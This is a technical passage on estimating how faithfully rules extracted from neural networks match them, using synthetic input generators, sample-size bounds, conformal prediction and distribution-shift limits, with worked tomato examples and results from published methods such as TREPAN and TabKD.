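The tomato network's five inputs form a one-hot code, in which exactly one colour and one size are 1. A generator that sets each input to 0 or 1 independently at random can produce 32 combinations, of which only six describe a valid tomato. The others include tomatoes that are both red and yellow, and tomatoes with no size.

The rule list derived from the weights matches the network on all six real kinds of tomato, but on only 25 of the 32 input combinations. A generator that doesn't exclude impossible combinations would therefore give a fidelity of about 78 per cent. All seven mismatches are on combinations that no real tomato has. Four are yellow with more than one size, two have several sizes and no colour, and one is the small red-and-yellow tomato from earlier.

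Drawing one colour and one size, then filling in their one-hot codes, avoids invalid inputs. Setting each bit at random and discarding invalid codes also works, but it can mean discarding almost every draw. For a feature with 14 values, such as one in the Adult Income dataset, setting each bit by coin toss produces a valid code about once in 1,170 draws.

Some impossible inputs are harder to spot, such as a hospital record with a discharge date before the admission date.

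### What each generator requires

The main generators differ in how much someone has to know about the missing data:

| Generator | What someone must have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws within each feature's range | Each feature's minimum and maximum | Makes extreme values as common as typical ones |
| Standard normal draws | A network whose inputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 | Fits skewed or discrete features badly |
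| Mixture of several distributions | The list of features | May resemble no real data |
| Independent draws from each feature's own distribution | A frequency table or real values for each feature | Loses correlations |
| Draws from an estimated joint distribution | Complete rows of real data | Produces few new combinations |
| Learned generative model | Real rows, or many queries to the network | Depends on what its designers trained it to do |
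| Draws near the decision boundary | Queries and, usually, a starting input | Makes close cases far too common |

Kodavanti and colleagues used uniform draws, but a single outlier can make most of them unrealistic. If one customer earns 2 million and nearly everyone else earns less than 100,000, 95 per cent of uniform draws represent incomes that almost nobody has. The problem grows with the number of features. If real values mostly lie in the middle half of each feature's range, then with ten features only about one uniform draw in a thousand has all its values there.

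Standard normal draws suit a network whose developers standardised its inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Many developers instead scale features to between 0 and 1, as Marton and colleagues assume for their decision trees. About two thirds of standard normal values fall outside that range, so with ten features, fewer than one draw in 40,000 would have every value within it.

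LIME's generator uses a little more information about the data. It draws from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the original data, according to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018). Even so, if hospital stays have a mean of four days and a standard deviation of five, about a fifth of the generated stays will be negative.

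Marton and colleagues also tried a generator that requires no knowledge of the data. For each feature, it randomly picks a uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson distribution. It then picks two random versions of that distribution and draws some of the values from each. The five types cover many shapes found in real data, including lopsided ones. But the generator can't match shapes to features, so it could give patients' ages the distribution of a rare event.

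### One feature at a time

With a frequency table for each feature, someone can draw every value as often as it really occurs. This is TREPAN's approach to discrete features. For continuous features, it would only ever repeat old values, so TREPAN smooths them with a kernel density estimate. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, use the same generator and give the formula, which in standard form is:

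f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − uᵢ)² / (2σ²))

Here u₁ to uₘ are the feature's values in the m training examples, and σ is 1/√m. The formula centers a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves. To draw a new value, the generator picks one training value at random and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of σ.

With 400 examples, σ is 0.05 whatever the feature's units. That hardly changes a weight in grams but would badly distort a proportion that varies only between 0.40 and 0.50. The features therefore need a common scale first. Each draw may also be nearly a copy of one person's real value, so an organisation that cannot release its data for privacy reasons may not be able to release this generator either. Releasing a table of broad bands would be safer.

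Drawing each feature separately loses any correlation between them. Suppose that on each of two farms, half the tomatoes are red and half are yellow, and half are big and half are small. On farm A, all the red tomatoes are big and all the yellow ones are small. On farm B, the reverse is true. The table shows the percentage of each kind of tomato on each farm, and the percentages that independent draws would produce for either farm.

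| Tomato | Farm A | Farm B | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, big | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| red, small | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| yellow, big | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| yellow, small | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| **Fidelity of "red means ripe"** | **100** | **50** | **75** |

Half of the synthetic tomatoes are of kinds the farm never grows. The estimate of 75 per cent is too low for farm A and too high for farm B. Drawing more tomatoes would not help, because the farms have identical frequency tables, so the generator draws tomatoes the same way for both.

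### How TREPAN chooses its queries

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of examples as the tree grows, because each test divides the training set further. If every test split the 303 heart patients evenly, a node four levels down would have about 19. Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to make up the shortfall with queries:

1. TREPAN gives every training example to the network and uses the network's class as the label. It also estimates each feature's distribution from these examples.
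2. It starts with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. To split a node, it takes the training examples that reach the node and draws more until it has at least 1,000. Every new draw has to satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node. Below "colour is red", for example, every draw is red, and its size comes from the size distribution.
4. It finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes, then tries adding conditions to turn it into an M-of-N test.
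5. For each new node, it draws more inputs to decide whether to stop there. In the published experiments, a node stayed a leaf if TREPAN was 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the inputs reaching it got the same class.
6. It moves on to the node with the highest score and repeats the process until it reaches a size limit or has no nodes left to split.

The score in the last step is:

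f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. The node's score, reach × (1 − fidelity), is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n and get a different class there than the network gives them. The leaves' scores add up to 1 minus the fidelity of the whole tree.

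On the equal tomato crop, a single leaf that always gives "not ripe" matches the network on four of the six kinds, so its score is 1 × 1/3. Splitting on colour produces a yellow leaf with a score of 0 and a red leaf, labelled "ripe", with a score of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The tree is now "red means ripe", which has a fidelity of 5/6. TREPAN would expand the red leaf next, and a test for small size would bring the total score to 0.

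The order in which nodes are split matters when the size limit stops the tree early. A node that 60 per cent of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95 per cent, scores 0.03. A node that only 10 per cent reach, with a fidelity of 60 per cent, scores 0.04 and is split first.

M-of-N tests complicate drawing synthetic inputs. If a path includes a test such as "at least two of these three conditions", the generator must also select which conditions to satisfy. If several such tests used the same feature, finding even one valid input could become a hard logic problem, so TREPAN does not allow two M-of-N tests on the same path to share a feature.

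TREPAN's generator can also waste queries on inputs that never occur. On farm A, in the branch where colour is red, it would still draw sizes from the frequencies for the whole crop. Half of its queries there would be small red tomatoes, and TREPAN would use one of its tests on them. Re-estimating the size frequencies from only the training examples that reached the red node would prevent this, but deep in the tree there may be too few examples to estimate them reliably.

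TREPAN treats the network as a black box, but it takes the training set as an input and uses it to build its generator. Craven and Shavlik measured its fidelity on real held-out examples. Someone without the training set could substitute published frequency tables or uniform draws, and the rest of the algorithm would run as before. The estimated fraction of inputs reaching each node, and so the order in which TREPAN expands nodes, would then depend on the substitute distribution.

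Dancey and colleagues simplified the process in their algorithm, ExLMT, which draws all its synthetic inputs before growing the tree and adds them to the training examples. This is easier to program, but it brings back the shortage of examples in deep nodes. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, a batch of 10,000 supplies about ten, whereas TREPAN would keep drawing inputs until the node had enough.

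### Keeping the features together

With complete rows of real data, a generator can preserve the correlations between features. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) first counts how often each full combination of discrete values occurs, then applies kernel density estimation to the continuous features within each combination. In effect, the generator picks a training row at random, keeps the discrete values and adds noise to the continuous ones.

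For farm A, this method would produce only big red and small yellow tomatoes. It never generates a new combination of discrete values, so if all the features are discrete, it only repeats the training rows. This is a drawback because Ming and colleagues introduced sampling partly to cover inputs that the network had not seen.

The noise also weakens correlations between continuous features. With eight continuous features and 1,000 rows, the formula that Ming and colleagues use sets the noise at about half each feature's standard deviation. A correlation of 0.9 in the real data would then fall to about 0.7 in the synthetic data.

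A 2018 experiment tested how the number of synthetic inputs affects the extracted rules. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 50 units on three datasets: physical measurements of abalones, a bank's marketing records and medical data about diabetes. They varied the sampling rate, which is the number of synthetic inputs divided by the number of training rows, doubling it each time from 0.25 to 8. For the abalones, the lowest rate gave roughly 800 inputs and the highest roughly 25,000. They ran each setting ten times and measured fidelity on real test data.

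Fidelity generally rose with the sampling rate, but the rule lists also became much longer. Ming and colleagues therefore recommend starting at a rate of 1 and increasing it until fidelity is good enough or the list passes some limit, such as 60 rules. The experiment shows that more synthetic inputs are better than fewer, but not that they are better than the real rows from which the generator was built, because none of the six rates corresponds to using only those rows, labeled with the network's classes.

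### Generators that learn

A generative model can learn correlations from real rows without a hand-written formula. Two well-known examples for tables are CTGAN, which trains one network to produce rows while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and TVAE, which learns to compress rows and reconstruct them. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) argues that these models are trained to produce realistic rows and so may miss the inputs on which a surrogate fails.

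That objection is fair when the inputs are used to train a surrogate. When they are used to score one, realism matters because the score should reflect the inputs the network will actually receive. Both models need real data for training, but a hospital could train either one itself and share only the generator, if it were satisfied that the generator would not reproduce patients' records.

Pereira and colleagues train their own generator without any real rows, using only the original model's outputs. Their surrogate is a network with a single layer of 32 hidden units, but the same queries could be used to train a decision tree. The method, TabKD, has three stages:

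1. The surrogate learns from uniform random inputs.
2. A second component divides each feature into eight bands, with the boundaries where the original model's output tends to change.
3. The generator and the surrogate then train in turns. The generator's goals are to spread its inputs evenly over every pair of bands from every two features, and to find inputs on which the surrogate and the original model disagree.

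The idea comes from software testing, where most faults depend on a few settings at a time. The paper's credit dataset has 23 features with eight bands each, which gives 253 pairs of features and 16,192 pairs of bands to cover. That is manageable, whereas there are 8²³ complete combinations.

Pereira and colleagues compared TabKD with five earlier methods on four datasets and four types of original model. It had the highest fidelity in 14 of the 16 cases. These are the results, in per cent, when the original model was a neural network:

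| Dataset | TabKD | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Credit default | 97.0 | 90.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| Mushrooms | 96.5 | 94.0 |

The comparison may be uneven because the earlier methods had a budget of 9,600 queries each, while TabKD may have made up to about 80,000. It trained for 630 rounds with 128 inputs per round, and the paper's wording suggests that each round used one new batch. The 90.9 per cent on credit default is also less impressive than it looks, because that surrogate's accuracy was 77.8 per cent, about what a model would get by always predicting that the client will pay.

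Where the bands were placed mattered most on the Adult Income dataset. When the original model was a group of decision trees built with XGBoost, replacing the learned bands with bands of equal width lowered fidelity from 81 to 42 per cent. The same change made almost no difference on the mushroom dataset, whose features are all categorical.

Inputs that cover every pair of feature values can still miss a rule that depends on three features. With three yes-or-no features, the four inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair of values exactly once. A network that gives "ripe" only for 111 would give "not ripe" for all four. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that more complex datasets may need larger combinations.

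TabKD trains the surrogate without real data, but Pereira and colleagues calculated all the fidelity figures on real held-out rows, which someone with only the network would not have. Scoring the surrogate on the generator's inputs instead would make fidelity seem too low, because the generator searches for inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree.

### Drawing near the decision boundary

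The decision boundary is where the network's output changes from one class to another. Thousands of inputs drawn far from the boundary may all get the same class, in which case a surrogate learns nothing from them. Laugel and colleagues noticed this problem in local surrogates, which imitate the network around one input. Their method draws inputs from a sphere around the chosen input and enlarges the sphere until the network assigns one of them a different class. It then draws the surrogate's training inputs uniformly from a second sphere, centred on that input.

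Suppose a network classifies tomatoes as ripe if they are more than 60 mm across, and we want to explain its output for an 80 mm tomato. Synthetic inputs drawn between 75 and 85 mm would all be classified as ripe. A sphere grown outward from 80 mm reaches the boundary at 60 mm, and inputs then drawn between 55 and 65 mm show where the class changes.

Laugel and colleagues scored the resulting surrogates on new inputs drawn around the original input, and compared them with LIME's. They used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a surrogate's scores separate the network's two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their surrogates averaged 0.85 on credit data, compared with 0.67 for LIME, and 0.79 on data about news articles, compared with 0.64. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood raised its average by only 0.03 on each dataset.

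When there are many features, most points drawn uniformly from a sphere land far from its centre, because most of the sphere's volume is near the surface. With 13 features, as in one of the datasets in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, half of the points land in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* instead draws each point's distance from a distribution that favours points near the centre.

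People who try to copy a model through its query service also use boundary sampling. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of such copying on tabular models, describes several attacks that use the explanations returned with each output. One, DualCF, trains the copy on pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Another, Autolycus, starts from a few seed inputs and changes the features that the explanation ranks as most important. Someone extracting rules could do the same if the network's owner provided explanations.

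Inputs drawn near the network's decision boundary are useful for building a rule model but misleading for scoring it, because most disagreements between the rules and the network occur there. Suppose the network's threshold for ripeness is 60 mm, the extracted rule's is 62 mm, and tomato sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 120 mm. The rule disagrees with the network only between 60 and 62 mm, so its fidelity is 98 per cent. On inputs drawn evenly between 55 and 65 mm, its fidelity would be 80 per cent.

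Scoring the two zones separately can correct for this. The zone from 55 to 65 mm holds 10 per cent of the tomatoes and has a fidelity of 80 per cent, while the rest have a fidelity of 100 per cent. Weighting each zone by its share gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, the correct figure. But the weights come from the distribution of tomato sizes, which the network cannot supply.

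## How many synthetic inputs are enough?

The generator determines which fidelity someone is estimating, and the number of inputs determines how close the estimate is likely to be. If the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the rules match the network on each input with a probability equal to the fidelity.

### Estimating fidelity to within a margin

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that an average of independent draws falls far from its true value. For n inputs, the chance that the observed share of matches is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, the sample must satisfy:

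n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 1 percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) therefore takes ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 inputs. A margin of 5 points takes 738, and a margin of 0.1 points takes more than 1.8 million. The number of inputs doesn't depend on the models, so a network with a thousand features needs no more than the tomato network.

The draws must be independent. Ten slightly altered copies of each of 100 inputs give a less precise estimate of fidelity than 1,000 separate draws, because the rules and the network tend to agree on all copies of an input or disagree on all of them.

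Someone who needs only a lower limit on fidelity can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as share prices. Its rule models are automata, simple machines that read a sequence one number at a time and then accept or reject it. An automaton passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 (5 per cent) of 600 fresh sequences. The formula gives a margin of 5 percentage points for 600 inputs, so a pass supports a fidelity of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

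Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for any fidelity, including 50 per cent, where results vary most from sample to sample. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is narrower when fidelity is high because it uses the observed number of matches. For 30 disagreements in 600 inputs, its lower limit is about 93 per cent, compared with 90 from Hoeffding's inequality. For 100 disagreements in 2,000, it runs from about 94 to 96 per cent, which is roughly the precision for which Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 inputs. The formula is useful for choosing a sample size before the result is known, but the exact interval is better for reporting the result.

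### When every input matches

If two models disagree on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all match is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest disagreement rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Matches in a row | Disagreement ruled out |
|---|---|
| 59 | more than 5% |
| 299 | more than 1% |
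| 1,000 | more than 0.3% |
| 2,995 | more than 0.1% |

If the rules and the network agree on all n synthetic inputs, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is about 3/n. Making this bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many inputs, while making the margin in Hoeffding's formula ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

The 95 per cent refers to the test, not to any particular rule model. A rule model that disagreed with the network on 1 per cent of inputs would match it on all 299 draws just under 5 per cent of the time. A test that allows one mismatch needs 473 inputs for the same assurance, and one that allows two needs 628.

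The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose someone plans for 299 inputs, finds one mismatch and then extends the sample to 473, hoping to find no more. The same rule model now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing to almost 8 per cent.

Even so, no sample short of the whole domain can prove a fidelity of 100 per cent. If a rule model were wrong on exactly one of the Adult Income network's 108,864 possible inputs, it would match the network on all of 1,000 uniform draws about 99 per cent of the time. Sampling can offer at most a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the test will not pass a model that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs.

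### Rules that random inputs rarely reach

A rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions applies to about one in a million (2²⁰) inputs drawn uniformly at random. A sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including even one input that the rule applies to. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take more than 3 million inputs.

An error in a rule that covers a millionth of the inputs can lower fidelity by at most a millionth, so it hardly affects the overall figure. But the error matters to someone who wants to rely on that particular rule, perhaps because it describes a rare disease. A reported fidelity of 99.9 per cent is no evidence that the rule is right.

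Stratified sampling solves this by drawing inputs separately inside each rule's region, the part of the domain where that rule decides the class. For the rule with 20 conditions, the generator fixes those 20 features and draws the rest at random, so every input tests the rule. In a rule list, it must also discard any input that an earlier rule would catch. As with the two zones around the decision boundary, the overall fidelity is a weighted average:

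fidelity = Σᵣ wᵣ · fᵣ

Here fᵣ is the fidelity within the region of rule r, and wᵣ is the probability that a random input falls in that region. For example, suppose a rule list has three rules, and someone draws 1,000 inputs for each:

| Rule | Share of inputs (w) | Matches out of 1,000 | Fidelity in region (f) | w × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 990 | 99% | 89.1% |
| Second | 9.9% | 950 | 95% | 9.4% |
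| Third | 0.1% | 600 | 60% | 0.06% |
| **Overall** | | | | **98.6%** |

An ordinary sample of 3,000 would contain about three inputs for the third rule, too few to show that it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Dividing all the matches by 3,000 without applying the weights would give an overall fidelity of 84.7 per cent. Sampling by rule makes the overall figure slightly less precise, with a margin of about 0.6 points instead of 0.4, because only a third of the draws go to the rule that covers most inputs.

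Someone without data may not know how often each rule applies, but if fidelity is at least 99 per cent in every rule's region, it is at least 99 per cent overall. With 20 rules, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 597 matches in a row for each rule, or 11,940 in total. A single rule tested alone would take 299, but 20 tests give 20 chances of a false pass, so each test can be allowed only a twentieth of the 5 per cent risk of error. The result still depends on how the generator draws inputs within each region.

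### Inputs that someone has already used

All these bounds assume that the rule model was fixed before the inputs used to score it were drawn. If a tree had memorised its 1,000 extraction queries and was scored on those same queries, it would match the network on all of them, and the table of matches in a row would wrongly rule out disagreement above 0.3 per cent.

The bias can be large even for ordinary trees. Johansson and colleagues found that leaf estimates based on training inputs were too optimistic by an average of 6 percentage points across 25 datasets, and by 19 points on a dataset of sonar signals.

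A second problem with extraction queries is that the algorithm chooses them. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars from networks that accept or reject strings, such as sequences of brackets. During extraction, their program records any badly nested strings that the network accepts. A single one proves that no grammar of the kind they extract can match the network exactly. But the proportion of such strings among the queries does not estimate how often the network accepts badly nested strings, because it depends on which strings the algorithm happened to query. They conclude that estimating this rate would require a separate stratified sampler.

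A fresh sample also becomes biased if someone uses it to choose between rule models. Suppose 20 rule models each have a true fidelity of 95 per cent, and someone scores them all on the same 400 inputs. Their scores vary by chance, and if they err on different inputs, the best will typically score about 97 per cent. For K candidates, the corrected version of Hoeffding's formula is:

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

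This correction divides the permitted chance of error, δ, equally among the K candidates, so that the chance of any estimate falling outside the margin is at most δ. A margin of 1 point requires 18,445 inputs for one candidate, 33,424 for 20, and 52,984 for 1,000, which is less than three times as many as for one. The alternative is to score only the winner again on new inputs, which needs no correction.

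Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, uses the second approach with TREPAN. The algorithm produces a series of increasingly large trees, with up to 31 tests each, and returns the one with the highest fidelity on a held-out tenth of the training examples. Craven then measures that tree's fidelity on separate test examples.

Some methods alternate between extraction and testing, revising the rule model whenever it fails. Each round gives a poor model another chance to pass by luck. Hong and colleagues point out that with up to B rounds, the chance of wrongly accepting a poor model in each round should be at most δ/B. For ten rounds, this raises the sample from 600 to 1,060 sequences per round. They allowed ten rounds in their experiments but used 600 sequences, the sample size for a single round, so the guaranteed confidence over all ten is only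 50 per cent. This probably made little difference to most of their results, because the accepted automata matched the network on a median of 99.6 per cent of the test sequences, far above the required 95 per cent.

When nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the sample can grow with each one. A formula that *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) credits to the computer scientist Dana Angluin gives the number of inputs that must all match in round i:

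nᵢ ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

*On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) explains a formula that allows the i-th round an error chance of δ/2ⁱ, so the chances over all rounds (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) never add up to more than δ. To rule out more than 1 per cent disagreement at 95 per cent confidence, the first round needs 369 inputs and the tenth needs 993. Da Silva and Yovine use this formula to test their grammars.

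It can be safe to score a rule model on its own extraction queries if the sample size is corrected for every model that the method could have produced. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) gives the sample size as ln(|E|/δ)/ε, where |E| is the number of possible models. For example, a single rule about 20 yes-or-no features can require each feature to be "yes", require it to be "no" or ignore it, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. With 2,497 random inputs (δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01), we can be 95 per cent confident that any of these rules that matches the network on the whole sample disagrees with it on at most 1 per cent of the domain. There may be no such rule, however. According to the paper, the best model in a class can still be far from the network.

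### TREPAN's stopping test

TREPAN used a bound of this kind in the 1990s to decide when a node should remain a leaf. If all the inputs that have reached the node so far have the same class, TREPAN calculates how many it needs to see before it can stop:

m = z²(1 − ε) / ε

Here ε is the share of other classes that TREPAN tolerates, and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. TREPAN then draws more inputs inside the node until it has m. If the network assigns any of them a different class, the node fails the test and becomes a candidate for splitting.

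Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, which makes z 1.645 and m 52. The exact calculation gives 59, as in the table of matches in a row. With only 52 inputs, a node where 5 per cent of inputs belong to another class passes about 7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the intended 5 per cent. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can also overestimate the number of inputs needed. At 99 per cent confidence, it gives 103 when 90 would be enough.

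Since a leaf gives every input the same class, a leaf that passes the test probably has a fidelity of at least 95 per cent. This does not extend to the whole tree, because TREPAN repeats the test at many nodes without correcting for the repetition, and some leaves never pass it but remain leaves because the tree has reached its size limit. The inputs also come largely from TREPAN's own generator, and Craven notes that PAC guarantees hold only for data from the true distribution.

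More queries should also improve the tree itself. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) proves that, as the number of samples grows, a tree built from them converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build given the exact input distribution and network outputs. The proof does not establish how many samples are enough, though, and even the ideal tree may differ from the network if its depth is limited.

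### Conformal prediction

A user may also want a guarantee about the next input. Conformal prediction offers one by letting the rule model output a set of classes when it is uncertain. *Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (Johansson, König and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to extracted models, keeping the share of inputs whose set omits the network's class below a level chosen beforehand.

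In its usual form, the method needs a calibration set of inputs, labelled with the network's classes, that played no part in extraction. Suppose there are 99 of them and the chosen level is 5 per cent:

1. For each calibration input, calculate how poorly the network's class fits the tree. One such score is 1 minus the share of that class in the leaf.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
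3. For a new input, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the set contains the network's class with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee holds even for a poor tree, because the tree can often output "ripe or not ripe", which is always correct but gives the user no information. The guarantee is therefore not a fidelity of 95 per cent in the usual sense, and the size of the sets matters as much as the error rate. In tests on 27 datasets, the sets met the guarantee and were, according to the 2014 paper, "rather efficient", meaning small.

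The error rate could average 5 per cent and still be much higher in some leaves. Boström notes that calibrating each leaf separately guarantees the chosen error level in every leaf. At the 5 per cent level, this takes at least 19 calibration inputs per leaf, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every class. A rare leaf may not have that many real inputs, but a generator can draw them from the leaf's region.

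Johansson and colleagues' 2022 method attaches a fidelity interval to each leaf. It is related to conformal prediction, but it is designed to give calibrated estimates rather than to cap the disagreement rate. Among inputs with an estimated fidelity of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent should match. In their molecule example, one leaf has an interval from 96 to 100 per cent, and another, which they label "indecisive", has one from 45 to 66. Across the 25 datasets, the average interval ran from 86.5 to 90.5 per cent and the observed fidelity averaged 88.2. The observed fidelity fell within the average interval on every dataset, although this does not show that each leaf's interval was right.

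Both methods need only the network's classes for calibration, so someone without data could use synthetic inputs. But *Interpretable and specialized conformal predictors* points out that the conformal guarantee requires the calibration inputs to be exchangeable with the new ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint probability. Synthetic calibration inputs are exchangeable with further draws from the same generator, but not with real inputs that have a different distribution.

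## Does fidelity on synthetic inputs carry over to real ones?

Fidelity on synthetic inputs can be far above or far below fidelity on real ones, and drawing more synthetic inputs does not close the gap. The gap can be wider the more the generator's distribution differs from the real one, but its actual size depends on whether the two distributions differ on the inputs where the rules and the network disagree.

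### The largest possible gap

Call the generator's distribution Q, the real distribution P, and the set of inputs on which the rules and the network disagree A. Fidelity is 1 − Q(A) on synthetic inputs and 1 − P(A) on real ones, where Q(A) and P(A) are the probabilities of drawing an input from A. The 1s cancel, so:

|fidelity under P − fidelity under Q| = |P(A) − Q(A)|

Mohri, in *Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same equation for a classifier's error rate under two distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest value that the right-hand side can take for any set A. For a finite domain, it equals half the sum of the differences in probability:

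TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Fidelity under the two distributions can differ by at most this distance.

Fidelity can differ between two distributions by the full distance between them. In the crop with few small red tomatoes, they make up 1 per cent and each of the other five kinds 19.8 per cent. In the crop with many, the shares are 40 and 12 per cent. The differences add up to 39 + 5 × 7.8 = 78 points, and the distance is half of that, 39 points. The fidelity of "red means ripe" also falls by 39 points, from 99 to 60 per cent, because the rule is wrong only about small red tomatoes, the one kind that is more common in the second crop. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a 2024 textbook, proves that there is always a set of inputs whose probability differs by the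 full distance, namely the inputs that are more common under one distribution than under the other. By contrast, the fidelity of a rule model that was wrong only about big yellow tomatoes would rise by just 7.8 points between the same two crops, from 80.2 to 88 per cent.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, n, so drawing more inputs reduces the sampling error but not this gap. With a million draws from the equal crop, the measured fidelity of "red means ripe" would be within about 0.1 points of 83.3 per cent, but that is still 23 points higher than the rule's fidelity on the crop with many small red tomatoes.

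Calculating the distance between the synthetic and real distributions requires knowing the real one. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out that even samples from both distributions are not enough to estimate the distance accurately in general. The paper uses a narrower distance that considers only the sets of inputs on which two models of a given type could disagree. But for one rule model and one network there is only one such set, and anyone who has real inputs can measure fidelity on those inputs directly.

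With many features, the bound often rules out almost nothing. Suppose a network has ten features, and all real values lie in the middle half of each feature's range. Uniform draws land in that region less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the distance between the synthetic and real distributions is more than 0.999, and the bound allows almost any fidelity on real inputs.

Another bound applies if someone knows that no input is more than k times as common in reality as in the generator's output. The real disagreement rate is then at most k times the synthetic one. If k is 10, a synthetic fidelity of 99.9 per cent guarantees a real fidelity of at least 99 per cent. In the ten-feature example, however, k is at least 1,024, so the same synthetic fidelity guarantees nothing about real fidelity.

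### Trees from synthetic queries, tested on real data

Marton and colleagues tested how well trees built from synthetic queries match a network on real data, using eight datasets, mostly from banking and medicine. For each network, they drew 10,000 synthetic inputs, labelled them with the network's classes and trained a tree on them with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. They did this ten times with each of three generators: uniform draws between 0 and 1, standard normal draws, and the mixture that picks a random type of distribution for each feature. The table gives average percentage fidelity on real test data. The last column is for the I-Net, which predicts a tree from the network's weights.

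| Dataset | Mixture | Uniform | Standard normal | I-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 95.5 |
| Medical insurance | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Breast cancer (original) | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 97.1 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 80.4 |
| Heart disease | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
| House loans | 77.0 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 100.0 |
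| Credit-card default | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 75.8 |
| **Average** | **73.2** | **72.8** | **59.7** | **86.2** |

No generator was consistently the best. Uniform sampling did well on house loans but badly on both breast cancer datasets, where the trees agreed with the network less than half the time. Drawing more than 10,000 inputs did not raise fidelity, which is consistent with the problem being the distribution of the inputs rather than their number. However, the comparison does not include trees built from the real training data, so some of the disagreement may come from the trees themselves.

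Marton and colleagues examined one of the credit-card trees in detail. It came from the mixture generator and matched the network on 82.7 per cent of the synthetic inputs but only 25.3 per cent of the real ones. It first checks whether the client paid more than 373,000 six months earlier. If so, the tree predicts that the client will not default, however often they have paid late.

Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a large payment. Almost all the others, 29,928 of them, end up in a single leaf that predicts default. The generator had made large payments common, so a test that is irrelevant to nearly every real client looked useful. By the bound, a gap of 57 points means that the generator's distribution was at least about 0.57 away from the real one. (The estimate is rough because the 82.7 per cent comes from the same queries that built the tree.)

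This tree was unusually bad. The mixture generator's trees averaged 69.2 per cent over ten trials on the same dataset. But someone without real data could not have known that this tree was worse than usual, because they would have seen only the 82.7 per cent figure.

Some of the higher fidelity figures in this case are also little better than a constant prediction would achieve. The tree with 25.3 per cent fidelity predicts default for all but 7 clients, so its fidelity is almost exactly the share of clients for whom the network predicts default. Always predicting "no default" would therefore match the network about 74.7 per cent of the time. The uniform trees match it 74.8 per cent of the time, and the I-Net's tree is only about 1 point higher.

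### Predicting a tree from the weights

The I-Net avoids synthetic queries to the network that it explains, but it needs a great deal of synthetic data beforehand. Marton and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They generate many artificial two-class datasets with the mixture generator, using different random settings for each class, and scale every feature to between 0 and 1.
2. They train a network on each dataset and keep its weights and biases.
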